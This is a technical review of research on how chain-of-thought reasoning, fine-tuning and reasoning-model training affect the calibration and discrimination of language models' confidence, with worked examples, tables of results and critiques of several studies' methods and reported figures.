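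The same doubt applies to the earlier success with four guesses. The four-guess prompt had a lower ECE than sampling in 14 of 15 comparisons. Tian and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes as a model answers more questions, starting with those it is most confident about. On that measure, the four-guess prompt beat sampling in only 8 of the 15. The measure depends on overall accuracy as well as ranking, so it doesn't test discrimination alone, but the result gives little reason to think discrimination improved as much as ECE did.

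Another of their experiments shows that calibration can improve greatly without any improvement in ranking. GPT-4 expressed its confidence by choosing from phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain", and the researchers converted each phrase to a probability. When they used the probabilities that people in a survey attached to the phrases, ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.241. When they instead used GPT-4's actual accuracy for each phrase on a separate set of questions, ECE fell to 0.082, while the measure of ranking got slightly worse. The improvement came from converting the phrases to more accurate probabilities, and GPT-4 was no better at recognising its errors.

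### A hypothesis about why models trust their own text

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a tuned model behaves as if it wouldn't have given an answer unless it was confident in it. The forum post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* offers a fuller explanation, which starts from how base models learn. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the post's author did no experiments.

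Pretraining text is often written by people who have information the model lacks. Suppose a document begins with a physics professor calling a method the state of the art in her field. A reader who has never heard of the method can infer that it's probably good, and that the rest of the document will treat it that way. A model that makes the same inference will predict the rest of the document better, so training teaches it to treat earlier text as evidence about the world.

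When the model generates text, it still tends to treat the earlier text as evidence, even though it wrote that text itself. If it invents a method to fill a gap in its knowledge, it treats the invention as evidence too, although the invention contains no new information. According to the post, fine-tuning makes this worse because it trains the model to write as an ideal expert would, and experts seldom write a sentence and then admit that it was wrong. The more the model's text resembles an expert's, the more reason the model has to treat it as evidence.

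The post also gives a simpler reason for overconfidence. An annotator only needs to know the right answer to write a good training example, but writing one that teaches a model to admit ignorance also requires knowing what the model doesn't know, which is harder to find out. Most examples will therefore show confident, correct answers, including to questions the model couldn't have answered. This could explain why Llama 3 8B was already so overconfident after supervised fine-tuning, before any reward model was used.

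The main hypothesis would predict ownership bias, since the same answer should seem more reliable in the expert's turn than in the user's. But the simpler explanation from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues predicts it too. A reader of the post raised a counterexample from OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. In one published chain of thought, o1 began to state a fact it hadn't yet worked out, stopped, and went back to derive it. If the hypothesis is right, training can at least partly overcome the habit.

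Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't look for ownership bias in base models, which would be a better test of the hypothesis. Researchers could give a base model a plain transcript of a conversation, with the answer under either speaker's name, and repeat the test after each stage of fine-tuning. If the hypothesis is right, the bias should start small and grow as training makes the model's turns more expert. If the bias were as large in the base model as in the fine-tuned one, fine-tuning could not be the cause.

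## What reasoning before the answer does to the answer's probability

A chain of thought is also text the model wrote, and the model processes all of it before answering. If fine-tuned models rely too heavily on their own text, reasoning should make them more confident. But reasoning would change an answer's probability even in a model without that tendency, because researchers are then measuring the probability of the answer given the question and the reasoning, rather than the question alone.

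### One answer, two probabilities

When a model answers a question $x$ at once, the probability of its answer $a$ is $P(a \mid x)$. When it first writes a chain of thought $r$, the answer's tokens have the probability $P(a \mid x, r)$, which depends on what that particular chain concluded. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, set out how this relates to the overall chance that the model ends up at $a$ when it reasons first:

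$$P(a \text{ after reasoning} \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

The sum covers every chain the model might write, each weighted by its probability. There are too many chains to add up, but researchers can estimate the total by sampling the model repeatedly. Agreement confidence is this estimate for the most common answer.

Suppose a question has a right answer, A, and a tempting wrong answer, B. Of the chains of thought the model might write, 60% end in A and 40% in B, and after each chain the model gives the answer it reached a probability of 0.98. The overall probability of A is $0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.02$, or about 0.6, but in any single run it is either 0.98 or 0.02. Calibration is measured over many answers, so the table assumes a hundred questions like this one.

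| Confidence measure | Answer it applies to | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | The answer from one chain | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Agreement confidence | The most common answer | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.40 |

Judged by its token probability, the model is badly overconfident, since it gives 0.98 to the answer from a single chain, which is right 60% of the time. The same model is badly underconfident if confidence is measured by the share of chains that agree, because the most common answer is always right but appears in only 60% of chains on average. The token probability also doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones here, since it is 0.98 for both A and B.

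Neither error is inevitable. If answers with a token probability of 0.98 were right 98% of the time, that probability would be calibrated. If the most common answer were right on only 60 of the hundred questions, an agreement of 0.6 would be calibrated too. Only experiments can show whether real models resemble the example.

### Reasoning pushes the two measures in opposite directions

The most detailed measurements come from models that answer questions about images. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested four tuned vision-language models with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. The test sets covered general knowledge about photographs (OK-VQA), maths with diagrams (MathVista), expert-level exam questions (MMMU-Pro-Vision) and pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet). The researchers calculated token probability by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and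 measured agreement across ten samples per question.

The table shows their results on MathVista. In each cell, the first number is without reasoning and the second is with it. Accuracy is for single answers.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.7%, 41.9% | 0.397, 0.513 | 0.521, 0.268 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 63.6%, 70.4% | 0.214, 0.224 | 0.242, 0.135 |
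| Qwen3-VL 32B | 70.9%, 80.8% | 0.174, 0.182 | 0.234, 0.126 |
| InternVL3 9B | 63.7%, 62.6% | 0.047, 0.200 | 0.179, 0.125 |

The effect is clearest in InternVL3 9B, whose token probabilities were well calibrated without reasoning. With reasoning, its ECE more than quadrupled while its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, so nearly all of the increase in ECE must come from higher confidence. ECE also rose for the other three models, even though their accuracy improved.

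Across four models and four sets of questions, reasoning raised the ECE of token probability in 13 of 16 cases. Two of the three exceptions are Qwen3-VL 32B on exam questions and pet breeds, where ECE fell by much less than accuracy rose, so greater accuracy probably explains them. Only Gemma's result on pet breeds looks like a real improvement. The ECE of agreement fell in all 16 cases.

Accuracy plus ECE is an upper limit on average confidence, and it indicates the direction of these changes. With reasoning, this sum rose in 15 of the 16 cases when confidence was measured by token probability, and fell in 15 of the 16 when it was measured by agreement between samples. Reasoning therefore seems to have made models assign a higher probability to each answer they gave, while making their answers vary more from one sample to the next, as in the 60/40 example.

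Welch and colleagues focused more on ranking than on ECE. Their main score, the prediction rejection ratio, measures how quickly the error rate falls as one discards the least confident answers. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0, largely regardless of the model's accuracy. With reasoning, the score for token probability fell in all 16 cases. For Qwen3-VL 8B on MathVista, it fell from 0.432 to 0.219, while the score for agreement rose from 0.345 to 0.684.

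Agreement was less reliable on the pet-breed task, where reasoning lowered its rejection ratio for all four models even though its ECE improved. Welch and colleagues included this task as a control because recognising a breed takes little reasoning. Their advice to rely on agreement is therefore better supported for questions that need several steps than for ones the model could answer just by looking at the image.

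Models trained to reason showed the same pattern, often more strongly. On MathVista, the token probabilities of Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking had a rejection ratio of 0.011, so they ranked answers about as well as chance, while agreement scored 0.767. But the Thinking version was trained differently from the ordinary one, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the reasoning.

The loss may also depend on how developers train a model to reason. Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, asked several models whether particular objects appeared in photographs. He measured confidence by the entropy of the answer tokens, with lower entropy meaning higher confidence. Among "yes" answers, entropy separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.899 for the ordinary Qwen3-VL 8B and 0.492 for the Thinking version. But the AUROC was 0.716 for GLM-4.1V 9B Thinking, a reasoning model from another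 developer. Each score is based on 34 to 51 wrong answers, and there was no version of GLM without reasoning for comparison, so reasoning may have lowered its score too.

For the Qwen model, the reasoning still contained some of the lost signal. The average entropy of the reasoning tokens had an AUROC of 0.647. This fits the 60/40 example, where the uncertainty lies at whichever step separates the chains that lead to A from those that lead to B, and that step comes before the model writes the letter.

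### What happens when researchers hide the answer in the reasoning

Welch and colleagues call the cause implicit answer conditioning. The model usually settles on an answer in its reasoning before formally giving it, so the answer becomes easy to predict from the preceding text, whether or not it is right. In one of their examples, a model measures something as 3 inches, both with and without reasoning, when the correct answer is 2. Its confidence in "3" climbs steeply as the reasoning converges on that number and ends up higher than without reasoning.

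One study cut off Qwen3-VL 8B's reasoning on MathVista at successive points and measured the probability of the answer the model eventually gave. This probability rose at almost the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

Raising every answer's probability equally wouldn't change the ranking, so the gains must vary between answers for reasons that have little to do with correctness. One likely reason is how often the reasoning names the answer. Answers named more often tended to have higher token probabilities, even among wrong answers alone. Agreement was almost unrelated to how often the reasoning named the answer.

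That is only a correlation, so Welch and colleagues also edited reasoning that Qwen3-VL 8B had already written. They replaced every exact mention of its final answer with a blank marker and recalculated the probability of the same answer. Because the answer was fixed, accuracy couldn't change. As a control, they blanked out an equal number of random tokens. The table gives the rejection ratio for token probability on questions where the reasoning mentioned the answer.

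| Text before the answer | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full reasoning | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Reasoning with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer in the reasoning recovered about 94% of the ranking quality lost to reasoning, while random masking recovered much less. This is strong evidence that stating the answer in the reasoning distorts the model's probabilities on questions of this kind.

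On MathVista, masking the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss. Random masking made the ranking worse than it was with the full reasoning, which suggests that blanks also damage the calculations. The recovery may also be small because mathematical reasoning can determine an answer without stating it. If the reasoning contains "12 + 5 =", blanking out "17" hides very little. The experiment measured only ranking, so it doesn't show whether masking would bring ECE back down.

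Welch and colleagues also checked whether long reasoning causes the overconfidence. Longer traces went with lower confidence, so they conclude that length isn't the cause. The finding doesn't fully support this, because models write more about harder questions, which should lower their confidence anyway. Within a single trace, confidence rose as the reasoning went on. A long trace may therefore be a useful warning sign when comparing questions, even if each additional step raises the model's confidence in its answer to a given question.

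In a more extreme experiment, Qwen3-VL 8B answered each of 200 MathVista questions repeatedly in one conversation, reasoning before each answer, with all the earlier reasoning and answers still visible. After a single round, the probability of the repeated answer rose close to 1, although the model had received no new information about the image, only a copy of its previous answer.

### Evidence from models that only read text

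Images might make the problem worse. As Welch and colleagues point out, a model can reason its way to a firm conclusion about a picture while the visual evidence is still ambiguous. But the conditioning argument also applies without images, and text-only models show signs of the same effect.

Li and colleagues tested nine tuned text models with between 1 billion and 9 billion parameters, all of which wrote their reasoning before the answer. They balanced the results so that half the answers were right, so a model that was fully confident in every answer would have an ECE of 0.5. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the token probability of the answer had an ECE of 0.484. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 0.98, much like the chains in the 60/40 example. Agreement among five samples had an ECE of 0.289 and ranked answers somewhat better, with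 an AUROC of 0.664 compared with 0.607 for token probability.

These models always reasoned before answering, so the results don't show whether reasoning caused their extreme confidence. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) reports much lower token entropy with chain-of-thought prompts than with ordinary ones on three sets of questions with fixed answer options. The lower entropy would not harm calibration if accuracy rose to match.

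Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide the most informative comparison in text, though their results at first seem to contradict the other studies. In *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, they tested GPT-3 on 229 yes-or-no questions that need some inference, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and on 100 factual questions. They report that chain of thought slightly lowered ECE but raised MacroCE, which they use to measure calibration on individual answers.

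Their headline figures average token probability with P(True). The table gives the results for token probability alone. The last column is 1 minus MacroCE.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | MacroCE | Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 60.3% | 0.255 | 0.678 | 0.322 |
| Chain of thought | 67.2% | 0.250 | 0.826 | 0.174 |
| Self-Ask | 60.7% | 0.176 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
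| Fact-and-Reflection | 64.0% | 0.139 | 0.529 | 0.471 |
| Majority vote among ten answers | 63.3% | 0.359 | 0.979 | 0.021 |

MacroCE combines two errors: how far the average confidence in right answers falls short of 1, and how far the average confidence in wrong answers exceeds 0. Zhao and colleagues define it as the mean of the two, but one of the values they report is 1.063, which is too high for a mean, so the figures appear to be sums. If $c_R$ and $c_W$ are the average confidences in right and wrong answers, the sum is

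$$(1 - c_R) + c_W = 1 - (c_R - c_W).$$

MacroCE therefore depends only on the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, so despite its name, it is closer to a measure of discrimination than of calibration.

That explains most of the contradiction. With chain of thought, accuracy rose by 7 percentage points and average confidence by about 6, so ECE changed by only 0.005, which is too small to count as an improvement on 329 questions. But the gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers shrank by almost half. If the model was overconfident throughout, average confidence stayed at about 0.98 for right answers and rose from about 0.66 to 0.80 for wrong ones. These estimates are rough because they combine two sets of questions, but they fit the finding that reasoning raises token probabilities for wrong answers too.

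Of these text results, the one in the last row of the table is closest to the masking experiment, but it keeps mentions of the answer instead of removing them. Zhao and colleagues sampled ten answers, chose the most common one, and measured its probability with all ten still in the context. That probability was close to 1 for almost everything and barely differed between right and wrong answers. The variation among the samples was informative, but the token probability didn't reflect it. A control with ten unrelated sentences would have provided stronger evidence that the repeated answers were responsible for the high confidence.

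Writing before the answer doesn't always do this damage. In Self-Ask, the model breaks the question into smaller questions and answers those first. Self-Ask improved both ECE and the gap with almost no change in accuracy. In Fact-and-Reflection, the model lists relevant facts, names sources for them, reasons about them and only then answers. Zhao and colleagues designed it to stop the model from fixing on the first fact, by analogy with anchoring in human judgement. If early commitment causes the overconfidence, a prompt that delays commitment should help.

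But the improvement may partly reflect how the researchers measured confidence. They averaged token probabilities over the whole output, and Fact-and-Reflection more often led the model to add remarks such as "There will need to be further research". Unusual wording like this can lower the average without changing how sure the model is of its answer. The remarks did carry some information, since accuracy was 25% when the model made them and 67% when it didn't, but they appeared in only about 9% of cases. When the researchers used P(True) instead, the gap for Self-Ask was much smaller than when the model answered at once, so this result also depends on the measure.

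### Why reasoning can make agreement too low

The underconfident case in the 60/40 example appears most clearly in base models. Nakkiran and colleagues measured these models' agreement confidence on GSM8K and on a second set of mostly competition-level maths problems. The models were well calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of samples gave it.

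Voting explains why agreement among samples can understate accuracy. Suppose each chain has a 60% chance of reaching the right answer, and the wrong chains end in many different numbers. In 50 samples, about 30 will give the right answer and no wrong answer will come close. The vote will be right nearly every time, while agreement stays at about 0.6. If most chains instead misread the question in the same way, agreement will be high and the vote will be wrong. This difference may be why tuned models with chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems.

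Nakkiran and colleagues believe that next-token training corrects this error when models answer immediately. It is less obvious why it doesn't when models reason first, since the correction would reduce the loss. For example, if a model's most common answer has a probability of 0.6 and is right 95% of the time, raising that probability to 0.95 would cut the model's average log loss by 0.33.

But the model could make this change only if it could predict, before writing its first token, which answer it would reach most often and how often. This is easy for the capital of France, but for a maths problem with several steps, the model usually can't do it without working through them. Reasoning is useful because it lets the model reach answers it couldn't have predicted, and on this account that same ability prevents calibration.

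### Testing whether the model can foresee its answer

Nakkiran and colleagues used their LoRA adapters to measure how well a model can predict its own answers. When the model reasoned first, the adapter had to predict the model's final answer without going through the reasoning.

They scored each adapter by the KL divergence between the model's distribution of answers and the adapter's prediction. In the 60/40 example, an adapter that predicted 50% for each answer would have a divergence of 0.02. An adapter that couldn't predict which numbers would come up, and gave 5% to each of twenty candidates including A and B, would have a divergence of 2.3. Scoring doesn't require the correct answers, because the adapter has to predict what the model will say and not what is true.

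The models that reasoned before answering were poorly calibrated, and their answers were hard to predict. The same was true of the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, when it answered in full sentences without any chain of thought. This case helps test the theory, which predicts poor calibration when a model can't predict its own answers, even if it doesn't reason first.

Still, most of the relationship comes from the difference between responses with reasoning and responses without it, which differ in other ways besides predictability. A better test would use the chain-of-thought prompt throughout and vary only the difficulty of the problems. If the explanation is right, a base model that reasons about $7 + 5$ should remain well calibrated, because it can predict the result, and its agreement should become too low only as the problems get longer.

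The theory concerns base models, but it helps explain why reasoning improved the calibration of agreement confidence in Welch and colleagues' tuned models. In both studies, reasoning seems to have lowered agreement relative to accuracy. This made the base models underconfident, since they were calibrated to begin with, but it brought the overconfident tuned models closer to their accuracy. For example, InternVL3 9B's majority answers on MathVista were right 66.0% of the time both with and without reasoning, but reasoning reduced the ECE of its agreement confidence from 0.179 to 0.125.

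## Whether longer reasoning makes stated confidence better or worse

In tuned models, a chain of thought tends to make answer-token probability less informative but agreement confidence better calibrated. Researchers disagree about how it affects stated confidence, especially in reasoning models, which are post-trained to reason at length before answering.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than ordinary models. But *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about judgements of scientific confidence, and *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath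 and Hiremath, 2026) does so for a small model answering trick questions.

The table shows how each study varied the reasoning and asked for confidence.

| Study | Models | Questions | Confidence requested | How the reasoning varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Six reasoning models and four ordinary counterparts, all with about 32 billion parameters | Factual questions and hard multiple-choice exams | One of ten levels, each with a phrase and a range | Reasoning models against ordinary ones |
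| Mei and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini | Five sets, from school science to obscure facts | A number from 0 to 100 | Low, medium or high reasoning effort |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Climate statements and possible causes of cancer | The confidence level that experts had assigned | Budgets from 0 to 24,576 reasoning tokens |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Llama 3.1 8B | 47 trick questions | A number from 0 to 1 | Four prompts, from a direct answer to thorough checking |

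The first study compares different kinds of model, while the others vary how much one model reasons, so their conclusions can all be true. Suppose an ordinary model and a reasoning model both get 70% of questions right, however long the reasoning model reasons. The ordinary model's stated confidence is 95%, while the reasoning model's is 80% after brief reasoning and 85% after long reasoning. The reasoning model is better calibrated at either length, but longer reasoning makes it more overconfident.

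### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

Yoon and colleagues told both reasoning models and ordinary models to reason step by step, assess their confidence in the answer, then choose a confidence level. Both kinds therefore reasoned before answering, and the comparison is between long and short chains of thought. Some reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence, so the researchers inserted a sentence to make them do it. Giving the ordinary models a separate turn for the same assessment didn't close the gap between them and the reasoning models.

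Two of the six question sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, mainly test factual recall, where reasoning improves accuracy only slightly. The table shows three of the comparisons on NonambigQA.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B, its reasoning counterpart | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4 32B | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
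| GLM-Z1 32B, its reasoning counterpart | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B Instruct | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE Deep 32B, its reasoning counterpart | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.743 |

Each reasoning model had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than its counterpart despite being less accurate, so greater accuracy can't explain these improvements. The reasoning models were still far too confident, but if all the models were overconfident in every bin, the reasoning models stated 7 to 13 percentage points less confidence on average than their counterparts.

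The results on exam questions are harder to interpret because accuracy usually rose too. On maths questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam set, EXAONE's reasoning version had an accuracy of 57.1% and an ECE of 0.205, compared with 34.3% and 0.336 for the ordinary version. Accuracy rose by more than ECE fell, so the reasoning version may have stated more confidence than the ordinary one. On SuperGPQA's other questions, GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 were equally accurate, but ECE was lower for GLM-Z1, at 0.327 compared with 0.460.

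Qwen3 should provide the cleanest comparison, because the same model can answer with or without long reasoning. But its reported results with long reasoning match those of another model, QwQ, to three decimal places on all six question sets, which is almost certainly a copying error. A separate experiment with a purely verbal scale does not have this problem and supports the same conclusion. On NonambigQA, long reasoning lowered Qwen3's ECE from 0.370 to 0.246 and raised AUROC from 0.600 to 0.710, with almost no change in accuracy.

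The headline result, that reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons, is slightly overstated. Six of the comparisons involve duplicated figures, and the count doesn't reflect R1-Distill-Qwen's higher ECE than its counterpart on one set of maths questions. The pattern is still consistent enough to support the main finding despite these errors.

### Whether exploring alternatives is what helps

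Yoon and colleagues attribute reasoning models' better calibration to "slow thinking", which includes considering other answers, checking and backtracking. On the factual questions, they stopped models at successive points in their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved as they reasoned further. The ordinary models mostly showed no clear trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before any reasoning.

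To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, the researchers edited R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought and asked the model for its answer and confidence again. Accuracy changed little unless they removed the reasoning entirely.

| Reasoning left in place | TriviaQA: ECE, AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042, 0.782 | 0.195, 0.749 |
| No assessment of its own confidence | 0.063, 0.763 | 0.187, 0.718 |
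| No hedges such as "I think" | 0.109, 0.837 | 0.262, 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161, 0.734 | 0.341, 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150, 0.689 | 0.359, 0.618 |

Of the partial deletions, removing alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning increased expected calibration error (ECE) the most. On TriviaQA, it led to slightly higher ECE than removing the reasoning entirely. A chain of thought that argues only for the final answer can therefore leave a model about as overconfident as if it hadn't reasoned.

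The evidence that exploring alternatives improves discrimination is much weaker. The edits to hedges and alternatives appear to start from chains that already lacked the confidence assessment, so the second row is the fairer baseline. Compared with that row, removing alternatives lowered AUROC by 0.029 on TriviaQA but raised it by 0.010 on NonambigQA.

This edit removed expressions of doubt as well as alternatives. In one example, the original reasoning considers several countries before concluding that the Order of the Elephant is probably Danish, while the edited version just says that it is associated with Denmark. Removing hedges alone raised ECE by about half as much as this broader edit did, so part of the benefit of "slow thinking" may come from the model conditioning on its own hedges.

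Those hedging expressions lowered confidence without better separating right answers from wrong ones, since AUROC rose when the researchers removed them. Yoon and colleagues attribute the rise to the model then using almost only two confidence levels on TriviaQA. That can't be the whole explanation, because merging levels that already rank answers correctly creates ties, which lower AUROC. The hedges had probably led the model to give some right answers lower confidence than wrong ones.

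A third experiment provides better evidence that the style of reasoning matters. The researchers gave three ordinary models a few examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to imitate. ECE, Brier score and AUROC improved for all three models on both sets of factual questions. GLM-4 improved most on NonambigQA, where its ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.126 and its AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.715, while its accuracy rose by less than three points. Copying lower confidence levels from the examples might reduce ECE, but it wouldn't explain why confidence became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

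However, extending a chain of thought by adding "Wait," to the end didn't consistently improve calibration.

### More reasoning from the same model

Mei and colleagues varied reasoning depth using OpenAI's effort settings for o3-mini and roughly equivalent token budgets for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Deeper reasoning improved accuracy and calibration when averaged over both models and all five question sets, although they write in their abstract that it makes models more overconfident.

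Much of that improvement probably came from higher accuracy, because ECE mostly reflects accuracy when a model is nearly always highly confident. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the correlation between accuracy and ECE across the question sets was −1, as one would expect from a model that always states the same high confidence. The correlations for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini were close to −1, while Claude's was weaker, at −0.69.

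On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered expected calibration error by 5.5 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, their stated confidence rose by only about five points.

The best evidence of harm comes from SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts. With deeper reasoning, the models became more confident but only slightly more accurate, and their ECE rose by more than their accuracy did.

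Mei and colleagues also separately examined questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. From low to high effort, ECE on these questions rose by seven percentage points for o3-mini and two for Claude. Since accuracy on these questions is zero, ECE equals the average stated confidence. The models became surer of their mistakes, but this doesn't show that their confidence became less useful. If confidence in right answers rose by ten points while confidence in wrong ones rose by seven, the two groups would be easier to tell apart. They measured calibration error but not discrimination, so their results can't rule this out.

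Asking for a number from 0 to 100 may explain some of the difference from the more optimistic study. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare probability instead of one of ten levels, the reasoning models lost their advantage in ECE on NonambigQA in three of four pairs, but they still had the higher AUROC in all four. With this format, a reasoning model can look no better calibrated than an ordinary one even though its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

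Calibration also depends on how the model uses the extra reasoning. Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of each model the first copy's reasoning and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On average, a neutral request slightly raised ECE, while asking the second copy to look for flaws in the reasoning lowered it. This fits the finding that considering alternatives helps. But while looking for flaws made o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 better calibrated, it made Claude more overconfident.

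### The claim of calibration drift

Hiremath and Hiremath propose a mechanism called hypothesis lock-in, in which the model settles on an answer in its first few words and its later reasoning tends to agree with what it has already written. Under these assumptions, the growing agreement makes the model more confident as it reasons for longer, but no more accurate, because its answer was set at the start.

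Each question has a tempting wrong answer. In one, the model must decide whether all C are A, given that all A are B and all B are C. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered yes with complete confidence, both when it answered directly and when it reasoned briefly first. Lock-in could explain that case.

The overall results don't support the theory nearly as well. Average confidence in the table is the sum of the reported accuracy and overconfidence.

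| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checking | 73.9% | 98.4% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The reported ECE values are impossible under the paper's formula, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. Without reasoning, for example, ECE must be at least 0.493, but the paper reports 0.044. The claim that calibration was worst after brief reasoning rests on these values, so it is unsupported.

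However, the model's overconfidence, measured as the gap between its confidence and accuracy, halved between the first prompt and the last. The model was almost certain of everything with or without reasoning, and the gap narrowed because accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. The model therefore cannot have always kept its first answer.

The only sign of drift is that the gap was larger after step-by-step reasoning than after a few sentences. That difference comes mostly from lower accuracy and could easily be due to chance. Only 574 responses were usable, about 115 for each of the five test conditions, and many were answers to the same questions. Hiremath and Hiremath discarded the other 58% of responses, which may have expressed doubt more often than those they kept. They acknowledge most of these limits and restrict their claim to small models and trick questions. They tested the larger Llama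 3.3 70B only without reasoning, so they have no evidence on whether larger models drift.

### When reasoning can't supply the missing fact

Another possible explanation for the conflicting results is that reasoning helps when a model can work out the answer, but not when it lacks a necessary fact. Lacombe and colleagues make this argument using reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which labels many of its conclusions with low, medium, high or very high confidence. They removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to guess them.

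Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly without reasoning. Accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576 tokens. This recovery doesn't fit the paper's claim that larger budgets "consistently" harm performance. On a similar task about whether substances cause cancer, reasoning lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 62.4%, and the largest budget didn't reverse the loss.

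The model also guessed labels that were too high on average, and reasoning initially made this worse. For the climate statements, the excess grew from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% at 384 tokens. This excess, which Lacombe and colleagues call overconfidence, is different from the model's confidence in its own answer. A model could be 99% sure that the experts chose "low confidence" and be perfectly calibrated. The study shows that reasoning can distort a model's judgement of scientific evidence, which is only indirectly relevant to whether the model's confidence in its answers matches its accuracy.

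Access to a search engine had a much larger effect than reasoning, raising the accuracy of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48.7% to 89.3%. However, the IPCC reports are public and print the label directly after each statement, and the paper describes no step to keep them out of the search results. The model may often have found the label instead of weighing the evidence.

Missing facts can't explain the whole disagreement either. Reasoning seldom supplies a forgotten fact on TriviaQA or NonambigQA, but the reasoning models were better calibrated on both. One possible reason is that trying to recall a fact can reveal that the model lacks it. Someone asked when a small town was founded may expect to remember, then realise they can't recall anything about it.

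### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish the two judgements in that example. Before reasoning, a model can estimate only whether it will solve the problem. Afterwards, it can estimate whether the particular answer it reached is right. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the reasoning, $\hat{y}$ the answer, and $c = 1$ means that the answer is right, the two confidences are

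$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c=1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y}).$$

Suppose a model solves a problem in six runs out of ten. Before each run, its confidence should be 60%. If it then finds an answer and confirms it by substituting it back into the problem, it should raise its confidence, perhaps to 99%. If it finds a contradiction, it should lower its confidence. A rise in confidence during reasoning is therefore reasonable when new evidence justifies it.

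In one of the paper's examples, a flu outbreak starts with one person and has infected 196 people in total after two rounds. The model has to find how many people each infected person infects per round. It writes the equation $1 + x + x^2 = 196$, which has no whole-number solution, and guesses 14. The correct equation is $(1+x)^2 = 196$, which gives 13. The model doesn't find its mistake, but it detects that something is wrong and lowers its confidence from 80% to 30%.

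Finlay and colleagues trained two models to state both confidences, rewarding calibration at each point. The table shows the averages for the larger, 30-billion-parameter model.

| Questions | Accuracy | Right answers: before, after | Wrong answers: before, after | Difference between right and wrong: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 81.7% | 0.936, 0.868 | 0.912, 0.646 | 0.024, 0.222 |
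| TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.899, 0.797 | 0.885, 0.525 | 0.014, 0.272 |
| GPQA | 58.0% | 0.890, 0.648 | 0.888, 0.504 | 0.002, 0.144 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.878, 0.534 | 0.876, 0.443 | 0.002, 0.091 |

Before reasoning, this model was about 90% confident on every set, including SimpleQA, where it was nearly always wrong. Afterwards, it was less confident in all its answers, especially the wrong ones. On SimpleQA, its average confidence fell from about 88% to 45%. That is still about 40 points above its accuracy, but reasoning evidently made its confidence better reflect the gaps in its knowledge.

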